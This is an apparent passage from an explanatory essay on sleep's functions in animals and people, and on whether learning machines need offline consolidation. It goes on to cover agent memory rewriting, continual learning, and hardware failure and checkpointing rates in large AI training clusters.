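These experiments help explain what makes a fly sleepy, which may differ from what sleep accomplishes. A driver who stops because fuel is low may also clean the windshield. Sarnataro and colleagues suggest that sleep first met a metabolic need and probably acquired functions such as memory consolidation later.

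### How large the memory benefit is

Newbury and colleagues combined studies in which healthy adults lost a whole night's sleep before or after learning something. They expressed the effect as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). On a test where that spread is 10 points, a *g* of 0.3 is a difference of 3 points.

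The last column below converts *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen person who slept would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If sleep had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Night without sleep | *g* | Chance that the person who slept scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| After learning, all studies | 0.28 | 58% |
| After learning, adjusted for unpublished studies | 0.17 | 55% |
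| After learning, test before any recovery sleep | 0.41 | 61% |
| After learning, test after recovery sleep | 0.18 | 55% |
| Before learning, all studies | 0.62 | 67% |
| Before learning, adjusted for unpublished studies | 0.46 | 63% |

Missing sleep the night after learning does little harm to memory on average, especially once people have caught up on sleep. One explanation is that the hippocampus can hold memories until the next chance to sleep. Another is that people tested straight after a sleepless night do badly because they are tired. Skills such as tapping a sequence with the fingers suffered more (0.45) than memories for facts and events (0.22).

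Losing sleep before learning impairs memory more than losing it afterward. The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis predicts this, since a brain that has not scaled back its synapses would have less capacity to learn. But sleep-deprived people also have more lapses of attention and cannot remember material they did not notice, so the average effect could reflect either or both of these causes.

The average study had only a 14% chance of detecting an effect of losing sleep after learning, if the true effect size is 0.28. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 205 people in each group for an 80% chance, or about 570 if the true effect size is 0.17. The studies that reported their methods most fully showed no clear effect. This could be because careful researchers find smaller effects, or because few studies were careful.

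Cordi and Rasch (2020), in *How Robust Are Sleep-Mediated Memory Benefits?*, reviewed failed replications and concluded that sleep's benefits for memory are smaller, less lasting and more dependent on the task than most researchers had assumed. For example, Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, could not reproduce an influential finding that sleep protects memories from interference by similar material learned later. With statistical power as low as 14%, though, six out of seven attempts to replicate a real effect would fail, so a failed replication means little unless the new study is large.

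The finding that people remember more after sleep has held up better than some narrower claims about sleep and memory. In the two experiments in *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep*, people remembered word pairs better after sleep, but contrary to an earlier study, the benefit was no greater for pairs they expected to need. In *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep"*, people recalled an average of 17.3 words after sleep and 13.4 after time awake. Dividing the difference by the spread of scores gives about 0.26, close to Newbury's average. By contrast, the reported memory gains from playing sounds during slow-wave sleep shrank year by year, according to *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*.

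The brain may still need consolidation even if missing one night has only a small effect. A shop can skip one day's stocktaking and catch up the next, but it will eventually lose track of its stock if it never does any. Researchers can't test whether memory works the same way, because it would be unethical to keep people awake for months.

Some consolidation may not require sleep. In a typical experiment on quiet rest, people learn a list of words or a story, then either sit quietly for about ten minutes or do a demanding task such as spotting differences between two pictures. Parra, Zhang and Radvansky (2026), in *Should we all just take 10?*, combined 51 such studies. Rest improved later memory, with effect sizes of 0.20 in healthy young and middle-aged adults, 0.57 in older adults and 1.18 in people with amnesia. The effect in the younger group was not much smaller than that of a night's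 sleep, but the comparisons differ too much to treat the numbers as equivalent.

This evidence has weaknesses too. The effects in younger adults became smaller in more recent studies, and removing nine outliers cut the average effect to 0.15. A preregistered replication by Humiston, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Resting States and Memory Consolidation*, found no significant benefit, though the result was compatible with their earlier positive one. Rest might also help only because the demanding task interferes with what people have just learned. Still, human brains produce ripples and reactivate memories during quiet waking, so a pause in new input probably does some of what sleep does. Spindles occur only in sleep, so whatever they contribute may require sleep.

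### Jellyfish, elephants and other hard cases

Sleep may not exist mainly to support intelligence, because even an animal without a brain seems to need it. *The Jellyfish Cassiopea Exhibits a Sleep-like State* (Nath et al., 2017) describes a jellyfish that has a net of neurons but no brain. It pulses less often at night and responds more slowly when disturbed. If researchers keep it moving at night, it is less active the next day. This suggests that sleep is older than brains, but it doesn't rule out a link with learning, because some jellyfish can learn. *Associative Learning in the Box Jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora* (Bielecki et al., 2023) reports training another species to avoid obstacles.

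Elephants have brains more than three times as heavy as ours, yet they may sleep very little. In *Inactivity/Sleep in Two Wild Free-Roaming African Elephant Matriarchs*, Gravett and colleagues (2017) fitted two elephants in Botswana with activity monitors in their trunks. The elephants slept an average of about two hours a day over 35 days, and sometimes went nearly two days without sleeping. The researchers inferred sleep from a motionless trunk and did not record brain activity, so they could have missed some sleep.

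Metabolism seems to explain differences in how long mammals sleep better than intelligence does. Sarnataro and colleagues point out that small mammals use more oxygen per gram of body weight than large ones and spend more of their lives asleep. A mouse, for example, sleeps far longer than an elephant, though it probably doesn't have more to remember.

Frigatebirds can put off most of their sleep. In *Evidence That Birds Sleep in Mid-Flight*, Rattenborg and colleagues (2016) recorded the birds' brain activity on flights lasting up to ten days. The birds slept for about 42 minutes a day in the air, sometimes with one half of the brain at a time, and for more than 12 hours a day on land. They evidently fly and find food on very little sleep, but the study did not test whether they learn or remember as well in the air as on land.

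Dolphins usually sleep with half the brain at a time, so they can keep swimming and watching for danger. In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption or Cognitive Impairment*, Branstetter and colleagues (2012) had two dolphins use sound to search for targets day and night, and one of them kept this up for 15 days. Each half of its brain presumably slept for part of that time, so sleep does not have to stop an animal from working continuously, at least on a task this simple.

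Some people may also need less sleep than others for genetic reasons. *The Transcriptional Repressor DEC2 Regulates Sleep Length in Mammals* (He et al., 2009) described two relatives with a rare gene variant who slept for a little over six hours a night, compared with about eight for family members without it. Such cases now look less certain because *The Impact of Mendelian Sleep and Circadian Genetic Variants in a Population Setting* (Weedon et al., 2022), which examined data on more than 190,000 people, found no link between reported short-sleep variants and unusually short sleep. Even if the original finding is right, people with the variant still need several hours of sleep a night.

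### Which functions an emulation would keep

The brain needs sleep partly because it is made of living cells and partly because it learns in the same network it is using, so the same connections have to store yesterday's experience and deal with today's.

| Possible function of sleep | What creates the need | Tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing waste | By-products of the brain's chemistry | Living cells |
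| Correcting the electron surplus | Mitochondria that burn food with oxygen | Living cells |
| Cutting the upkeep of synapses | A neuron's limited energy, space and supplies | Living cells |
| Keeping neurons selective | Connections that learning has strengthened | Learning |
| Replaying memories | New memories that have to fit in with old ones | Learning |

Synaptic homeostasis appears under both headings because scaling back synapses saves energy and makes room for new learning. There is strong evidence that replay matters in rodents, but it is much less clear how many hours of human sleep it takes up.

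An exact emulation of a human brain would still have both kinds of need, because it would have to copy the chemistry inside each cell as well as the connections between cells. If human sleepiness depends on mitochondria, as a fly's does, the emulation's simulated mitochondria would leak simulated electrons, and it would get sleepy as a person does.

The designers of a brain emulation could leave out metabolic waste and mitochondria, since a simulated neuron does not have to burn food. That would remove one need for sleep, but the same chemistry may also signal when the brain should sleep. If the designers removed that signal without replacing it, the emulation might stay awake indefinitely while its connections grew stronger and its hippocampus ran out of room for new memories.

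The second kind of need would remain, because the emulation would still learn as a brain does. Replacing a tired emulation with a copy saved when it was fresh, as Shulman suggests, would avoid this need only by discarding everything it had learned since. That may be acceptable if the emulation is doing an hour of bookkeeping, but not if it is a scientist in the third year of a project.

Running the emulation faster wouldn't by itself change the share of time it spends asleep. At ten times human speed, eight hours of sleep takes 48 minutes, and sixteen hours awake takes 96. The share falls if the emulation works at human speed, for example because it spends the day talking to people, and speeds up only to sleep. It would then need 48 minutes of sleep for every 16 hours of work, so it could work about 95% of the time instead of 67%.

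Designers might also shorten the sleep. If they knew which synapses to spare, a program could pause the emulation and scale back the rest in one step. Nobody knows how to choose them yet, and a mistake could erase memories or change the emulation's personality.

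## Whether learning machines need an offline phase

The brain has to learn in the same network it is using. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed during use. The weights therefore gain nothing that needs consolidating, and an agent keeps only what it or its software saves.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model whose weights stay fixed after training to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. An agent with saved notes is more like a patient who keeps a diary. Notes may be enough for many jobs, but they are a poor way to acquire a skill, and they get harder to use as they get longer. Developers therefore have reasons to want models whose weights keep changing during use, and such models might need something like sleep.

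### How new learning erases old

A network with two weights can show the main difficulty. Suppose it scores whether an animal is a bird by adding one weight if the animal has wings and another if it has feathers. Both weights start at 0. Task A is to give a sparrow a score of 1. Training raises both weights equally, since the sparrow has both features, and stops when each is 0.5. Task B is to give a bat a score of 0. The bat has wings but no feathers, so training lowers the wings weight to 0 and leaves the feathers weight unchanged. The bat's score is now right, but the sparrow's has fallen to 0.5.

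Weights of 0 for wings and 1 for feathers would get both animals right, but training on bats alone never raises the feathers weight. If the model trains on the sparrow again, both weights rise by 0.25. Training on the next bat returns the wings weight to 0, which leaves the sparrow with a score of 0.75. Each further round halves the remaining error, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training, and interleaved training is training that alternates between old and new examples. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly compared interleaved training with training on new examples alone to explain why the brain has two memory systems. They taught a network facts about plants and animals, then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot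 fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick but damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples was slower but did little damage. They suggested that replay from the hippocampus protects old knowledge in the cortex in the same way, by introducing new memories gradually.

A practical drawback of interleaved training is that it requires the original data for everything the network has already learned, as *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* points out. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers with a lot of new data to add usually abandon the existing network and repeat the whole training with the earlier data included, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

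*Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to protect old learning without keeping the old data. After each new task, the researchers fed the network random noise in which each pixel was on about as often as in past training images. They strengthened a connection when the units at both ends fired in sequence, and weakened it when only the receiving unit fired. The network never saw an old image during this phase, so anything it replayed had to come from its weights.

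The table shows accuracy after small networks learned ten kinds of image, two kinds at a time. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pair after another | 19% | 19% |
| With a sleep phase after each pair | 48% | 45% |
| With 0.75% of the old images mixed in | 80% | 39% |
| With both | 86% | 58% |
| All ten kinds at once | 98% | 72% |

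A network that remembered only the last of the five pairs would score 20%, so ordinary training had erased almost everything learned from the earlier pairs. The sleep phase recovered a good part of it, which means the old knowledge was still partly present in the weights. In a simpler test with four images, the sleep phase worked by weakening the connections from the old images' pixels to the outputs for the new images. This resembles the selective weakening that Tononi and Cirelli propose for the sleeping brain.

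Protecting old knowledge can also weaken new knowledge. On a set of bird photographs, the sleep phase raised accuracy on the first half of the species from 5% to 63% but lowered it on the second half from 95% to 45%. The average of the two rose only from 50% to 54%.

Other methods need no separate phase. Tadros and colleagues also tested one that restricts each change to the weights during training so that it interferes less with earlier tasks. This method reached 77% on the digits, well above the sleep phase alone, but only 34% on CIFAR-10. In another approach, a network generates its own imitations of old examples and trains on them alongside the new ones. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) reports that this can prevent forgetting on toy problems. A learning network evidently needs to protect what it knows,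 but it does not have to go offline to do so.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity by training image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, the simplest kind.

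Continual backpropagation kept such networks able to learn for as long as the researchers trained them, whereas a pause would do nothing for them. The method is ordinary training with one addition. At intervals, it finds the unit that contributes least to the network's output and gives it new random incoming weights. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 after every 200 updates. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. The repair takes place during learning, so it does not require an offline phase either.

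Loss of plasticity may be milder outside the laboratory. Liu and Mou (2026) found in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that networks lost much less plasticity when one task blended gradually into the next. Most earlier experiments had switched tasks abruptly, but changes such as a shift in a word's meaning are rarely so sudden.

Models can also become worse at learning without abrupt changes in their training data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. Every size of model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. Three of the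 smaller models did so even when all eight languages were mixed throughout training. The researchers measured several changes inside the networks, such as units becoming nearly inactive, but none fully explained the decline.

Larger models lasted longer. If *P* is the number of weights and *T* the number of five-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins, the results fit

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

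Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extending the formula to a billion weights gives a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. An agent that learned from ten million tokens a day would take almost 500 years to process that many. But developers already train some models of this size on two trillion tokens or more before release, so the model's plasticity might already be declining when it is released.

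### Offline work on text

Deployed agents already do a kind of offline processing that works on text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The simplest form is sleep-time compute, described in *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025). After a user uploads a long document, the model can work out what the document implies and write it down before the user asks anything. The model turns the original context *c* into an improved context *c′*, then uses *c′* to answer the question *q*.

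On mathematics problems that the researchers had split into a background and a question, having the model prepare notes on the background in advance gave the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computing after the question arrived. When ten questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated earlier. The method helped less when the question was hard to predict from the background. On the easier set of problems, the model did slightly better without the notes when it had plenty of computing for each question, perhaps because the notes contained distractions. This preparation is more like reading documents before a meeting than consolidating memories, because its purpose is to answer faster.

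Anthropic's "dreaming" is closer to consolidation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that the company announced it on 6 May 2026. Agents add to their memory files as they work, and over many sessions the files accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a dream reads one memory store together with the transcripts of up to 100 sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and patterns that recur across sessions added. Compaction, by contrast, shortens a single conversation.

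Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by the legal AI company Harvey, whose agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. Harvey's rate must have started at about 17% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. Agents that already finish most of their tasks would presumably gain less.

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) provides better evidence because it compares its method with nine other memory systems and with no memory at all. In this method, one model writes notes after every session without looking at older notes. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model takes the new notes and any old ones the agent has recently used, checks them against the original transcripts, and writes a replacement set. Information left out of the new set is lost from the agent's active memory. The researchers trained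 the second model by rewarding it when its notes helped the agent succeed at later tasks.

Agents succeeded on simulated science experiments 41.1% of the time with this system, 34.1% with the best alternative and 28.7% with no memory. The system's final memory was one-twelfth the size of the best alternative's. Its advantage was much smaller on household tasks (60.2% against 58.4%) and web tasks (52.3% against 52.0%).

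Some of the benefit came from removing mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lives. Its raw notes listed both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal, and they also described an impossible action involving an elephant. The agent repeated this action until it ran out of steps. With the rewritten notes, which contained an instruction to compare the animals in front of it, the agent finished in three steps. Rewriting could also remove too much. An agent looking for an alarm clock and a lamp failed because the rewritten notes had general advice about examining objects in place of the items' locations.

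Ye and colleagues also varied how often the rewriting happened. On the science tasks, rewriting after every session did worse than rewriting after every ten, probably because one session is too little to show what recurs. Waiting 20 sessions was also worse, perhaps because the model then had too much to sort through. Timing mattered less on the household tasks. This is some of the best evidence for a periodic phase, since it suggests that an agent can learn things from a batch of experiences that it would miss by processing each one as it arrives.

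### Ten simulated days

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) used a nightly rewrite to test the overfitted brain hypothesis, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed in 2021 to explain why dreams are strange. A learner with few examples can overfit, or fit them too closely, like a student who memorizes the answers to past exams and then fails a new one. Engineers reduce overfitting by adding noise to a network's training data. Hoel proposed that dreams do the same by replaying the day in distorted form, which should help with new situations and do little harm to memory.

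Zou gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, which is roughly what an American reads or hears in a day. Every night the model rewrote its text memory from the day's transcript. In some runs, Zou first corrupted 5% to 40% of the messages, either by changing details to plausible wrong ones or by inserting passages of *Moby-Dick*. Zou ran each of the ten conditions on three conversation histories. The table gives averages for four conditions.

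| Nightly procedure | Recall after ten nights | Recall of facts spread over several sessions | Points lost overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite, latest messages kept | 14% | 0% | 26 |
| Rewrite from the true transcript | 76% | 71% | 8 |
| Rewrite with wrong details in 40% of messages | 60% | 45% | 21 |
| Rewrite with random text in 40% of messages | 76% | 73% | 14 |

The gap between 14% and 76% depends heavily on a limit that Zou set to imitate human forgetting. The memory could hold only 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, or 9% of the ten days' tokens. Without a rewrite, the agent in effect kept only most of the last day, so a score of 14% is about what one would expect. A million-token context window could have held the first seven days word for word, and a search tool could have looked up the rest. Zou tested neither, so the result shows that a good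 summary helps when space is short, but not that every agent needs one.

To test whether distorted replay helped with new situations, Zou scattered hints at facts about the user through the conversations. For example, one user mentioned leaving a plant half repotted because time had run out. An agent that applied this hint would divide later tasks into short parts. With a clean rewrite, the agent acted on 64% of these facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53% in different ones. With corrupted transcripts, the figures were 53% to 64% and 36% to 44%. Contrary to Hoel's prediction, no kind or amount of corruption helped, although 12 facts per history may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

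The random text did little harm because the model recognized it. In one run, the memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and nothing from *Moby-Dick*. Zou points out that Hoel's idea assumes a learner that has only its own experience to learn from, whereas a language model has been trained on enough text to distinguish a whaling story from a conversation about houseplants. The agent's weights also stayed fixed, and overfitting is mainly a problem of learning in weights. The experiment is therefore evidence against using distorted replay to improve an agent's notes, but much weaker evidence about human dreams.

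### Sleep that changes the weights

Behrouz and colleagues go further and change the model itself. Their network contains a chain of memory blocks that update their weights at different rates. The frequently updated blocks learn new information quickly but also lose it quickly. The sleep phase moves what they have learned into slower blocks before the next update can erase it.

The first stage, consolidation, begins by calculating the next update to a fast block without applying it. The procedure builds a second version of the model with the update and a small set of new weights in the slower block. It trains only those new weights until the second version responds like the original. The update then takes effect in the working model, and the new weights preserve what the update would have erased. Each sleep therefore uses some extra capacity.

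In the second stage, also called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. The procedure trains a separate copy on each piece and rewards the model for the pieces that made a copy better at the task.

In one experiment, models answered questions about a passage without seeing it. They got 31.9% right without having read the passage, 33.4% after ordinary training on it, and 48.9% after the full sleep procedure. Without the dreaming stage, in which the models practice on material they wrote themselves, the score was only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from that practice. SEAL, an earlier method that also has models practice on self-written material, had already reached 46.7%. When the models had to learn 200 passages, the full procedure scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%.

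The consolidation stage did better on a test in which models learned to translate two languages they had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained. A version with three levels of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. These experiments used benchmark tasks and small models, with at most 8 billion weights in the versions the paper names. They show that the approach can work, but not that it would keep a large model improving through months of real jobs.

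### Letting a copy do the sleeping

If a learning machine does need an offline phase, it might still work around the clock, because a copy can go through the phase while the original keeps working. Anthropic's dreams already run this way. A dream changes only a clone of the memory store, so agents can keep using the original for the minutes or hours the dream takes. They switch to the new store when it is ready, and the operator can discard it if it is worse.

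The same should be possible for weights. Behrouz and colleagues describe a model that takes in no new data while it sleeps, but their procedure leaves the working version unchanged until the last step, so that version could keep answering users in the meantime. A person cannot do this because the same brain has to both work and sleep, although dolphins come close by resting half of the brain at a time.

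However, the copy needs its own computer. Suppose a digital mind needs one hour of consolidation for every two hours of work, as people do. Running the copy alongside the original lets the original work 24 hours a day but takes one and a half computers. Two thirds of the computing time then goes to work, the same share as when a single machine works for 16 hours and sleeps for 8. The copy removes the interruption, which matters to users who need answers at night, but it doesn't increase the work done per chip.

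How much this matters depends on the real ratio, which is probably far lower for text. Zou's 30 runs cost about $1,990 at list prices, or less than $7 per simulated day, including all the questions the agent answered and the corrupting of transcripts. Training costs more. Tadros and colleagues found that their sleep phase took about as much computing as learning another task, though they thought they could reduce this.

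Consolidating a copy while the original keeps working also leaves the copy out of date. If a dream takes three hours, the new store contains nothing from those three hours. With text, the software can keep the latest notes alongside the new store until the next dream. With weights this is harder, because the original keeps learning while the copy consolidates, and somebody has to combine the two resulting networks.

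### Merging, errors and checks

Combining networks is difficult even in the bird example. Suppose one copy of the untrained network is trained only on sparrows and ends with both weights at 0.5. Another is trained only on bats, which already get the right score of 0, so its weights stay at 0. Averaging the two copies' weights gives 0.25 for each. The sparrow then scores 0.5 and the bat 0.25, so the merged network gets both wrong. Training one network on both copies' examples would solve the problem, but only if both copies had stored them.

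Behrouz and colleagues define their method so that several small models can teach one larger model, which might avoid averaging. Their own sleep phase uses only the version in which a model teaches an enlarged copy of itself.

Text is easier to merge, but there can be too much of it. A company with 1,000 agents that each complete five sessions a day produces 5,000 transcripts daily, enough for 50 of Anthropic's dreams. If each dream took half an hour and started from the previous one's output, processing one day's transcripts would take 25 hours. The company could run the dreams in parallel, but it would then have 50 memory stores to reconcile. It could also process only a sample of the sessions, but it might miss a rare but important one.

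Shared memory spreads mistakes as well as lessons. A false entry reaches every agent that reads it, whereas a person's false memory mostly affects that person. Zou's experiment included questions whose answers appeared in several messages, and it corrupted some of those messages but left at least one intact. The agent answered 75% of these questions correctly with no corruption and 79% when the corruption was random text, but only 40% when it was a plausible wrong detail. The rewrite had stored the wrong detail as fact even though the right one was in the same transcript. Keeping the transcripts helps because a later rewrite can check entries against them, as Auto-Dreamer does.

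Someone should therefore check the result of an offline phase before agents rely on it. People can read a memory stored as text, but one of 117,000 tokens is about 90,000 words and would take six hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer could read only the changes, but a dream may reorganize the entire memory.

Developers have to test how an updated model behaves, including on tasks unrelated to what it just learned, because nobody can check new weights by reading them. Small declines are hard to detect. If an update raised the failure rate on some task from 1% to 2%, testers would need to run about 2,300 examples on each version for an 80% chance of noticing. Developers can run these tests on copies without interrupting the original, but the original cannot use the new learning until the tests are finished. If testing takes a month, the model in use is always at least a month behind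 what its copies have learned, however short their offline phase is.

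## Hardware failure, maintenance and downtime

An AI system stops when its hardware breaks. A single chip can run for years without trouble, but the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips at once, so something breaks several times a day.

### Why large clusters fail often

Developers train large models on clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one computer. A typical server holds eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. At every training step, the GPUs work on different parts of the calculation, then exchange results before starting the next step. If one GPU stops, the rest have to wait, so a single failure usually halts the whole job.

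Suppose a chip runs for an average time *m* before it fails. If chips fail independently, *N* of them together fail *N* times as often, so the mean time between failures for the whole job is

*M* = *m*/*N*

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training its largest model on up to 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 3.1 hours. Multiplying that interval by the number of chips gives one interruption per 5.8 years of chip running time. At that rate, a job on eight of these chips would run for about 260 days on average between interruptions. If interruptions are equally likely at any time, the chance of running for a full day without one is 99.6% for the eight-chip job and 0.04% for the full cluster.

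The 5.8 years is not the lifespan of a chip, partly because it counts interruptions that chips did not cause. Faulty chips (148) and faulty chip memory (72) together caused more than half of the interruptions, but software bugs caused 54 and network equipment caused 35. (The paper prints 30.1% as the share for faulty chips, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) Some chips also work again straight after a failure. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, gives the example of a memory error that kills the program using that memory but leaves the rest of the chip usable, so a new copy of the program can start on the same chip.

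The same arithmetic applies to every other component. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that if the link between each chip and the network lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour.

### Failure rates since Llama 3

The failure rate per chip varies about tenfold between clusters, so it is hard to predict one cluster's failures from another's. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-chip jobs on the company's research clusters. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, and give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips. Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, analyzed the training of the Solar Open model on 480 of Nvidia's newer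 B200 chips in late 2025.

| Training job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Running time per chip for each interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's research clusters | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 years |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 3.1 years |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| Meta at larger scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |

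The figures for the 32,000-chip job assume eight chips per server. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the Solar Open interruptions include runs that operators ended themselves.

Meta's interruption rate improved after Llama 3, partly because engineers became quicker to remove faulty chips. Faulty computation in the chips fell from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth, at 7.4%, and chip memory became the top cause, at 22.9%. Memory may be a growing problem. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on H100s as on older A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which could account for most of the increase.

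The improvement disappears at 100,000 chips. By Meta's figures, failures become nearly nine times as frequent when the number of chips triples, though they should only triple. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, so the extra network equipment may be part of the reason.

A few bad machines often cause much of the trouble. In the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was not used in a training session. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. A Delta server logged an error about every 67 hours, or every 190 hours with the worst chips excluded.

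Each error on Delta took an average of 0.3 hours to deal with, so a server's availability was 67/(67 + 0.3), or about 99.5%. Cui and colleagues assumed that every error interrupted the server, including memory errors that faulty user programs can cause. This helps explain why 67 hours is so much shorter than the 260 days that Meta's figures imply for eight chips.

Much of the downtime in training comes from causes other than broken chips. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. In 17.3% of the incidents, people had stopped the job to change its code or data. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), which covers a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 chips, attributes 41% of maintenance tickets to hardware, 46% to software and 13% to the building or its environment.

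### How quickly engineers recover

When a ByteDance job failed with a clear error message, detecting the problem took about a minute and locating it took 2 to 15 minutes. Jobs that hung were harder to diagnose, and one took engineers more than an hour and a half. ByteDance's system therefore removes a group of servers rather than searching for the exact fault, which would leave the other chips idle. In a job on 9,600 chips, it may remove eight servers when only one or two are faulty. It also keeps spare servers ready, about four for a job that uses 1,024.

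Faster recovery reduces the number of spares an operator has to buy. In a simulation by Cui and colleagues, a month-long job on 800 chips needed 160 spare chips when each recovery took 40 minutes and 40 spare chips when each took 5 minutes.

AI now also helps with repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses broken machines in Google's data centers. The system cut downtime by 18.3% for machines with GPUs and 16.1% for those with TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

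Large training jobs now spend a much larger share of their time on useful work. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a survey that found Meta spent 56% of the training time of an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures. Llama 3 spent more than 90% of its training time on useful work. Wan and colleagues report 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips, and Meta's later job on 32,000 chips achieved 95–97%. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives 99% for a cluster of thousands of chips, after engineers reduced the daily rate of hardware failures from 2% to 0.1%.

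### How often to save

A failed training job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. The job has to repeat any work it did after that checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the amount of repeated work, but the chips may have to wait during each save.

Let *C* be the time that a save takes, *T* the time between saves, and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving uses a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes halfway between two saves on average, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M*. The total share of time lost is therefore

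*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young-Daly interval:

*T* = √(2*CM*)

Llama 3's training run had a mean time between failures, *M*, of about 185 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would each take about 5% of the time, and a ten-minute restart after each failure would take another 5%.

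Lablup applied the formula to the Solar Open run, where a save took about 18 seconds for most of the training and *M* was 56.2 hours. The best interval was 45 minutes, with an expected loss of 1.3%. The team actually saved every 134 minutes, for an expected loss of 2.2%. An interval about three times the best one therefore added less than one percentage point to the expected loss, so operators don't need to know *M* precisely.

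The average interruption lost about an hour of training, but restarting the job took longer. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted it and 3.3 hours when people did. Reading the checkpoint and training data back into the servers took about half an hour of that time. After serious faults, the software got the job running again in only 4 of 12 cases.

At the best interval between saves, the share of time lost is √(2*C*/*M*), so quadrupling the size of a cluster doubles it. At 100,000 chips, with a failure every 18 minutes, a one-minute save would lead to the loss of a third of all computing time. Engineers have therefore made saving much faster. ByteDance's system copies the job's state to other servers while training continues, so each save delays the chips by at most 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a standard method. This allows it to save after every training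 step with less than 1% overhead.

When failures are frequent, restart time becomes the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on almost 100,000 chips took up to 10 minutes. Just reconnecting the chips took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, only 44% of the time would go to training, which is less than the share of the day a person spends awake.

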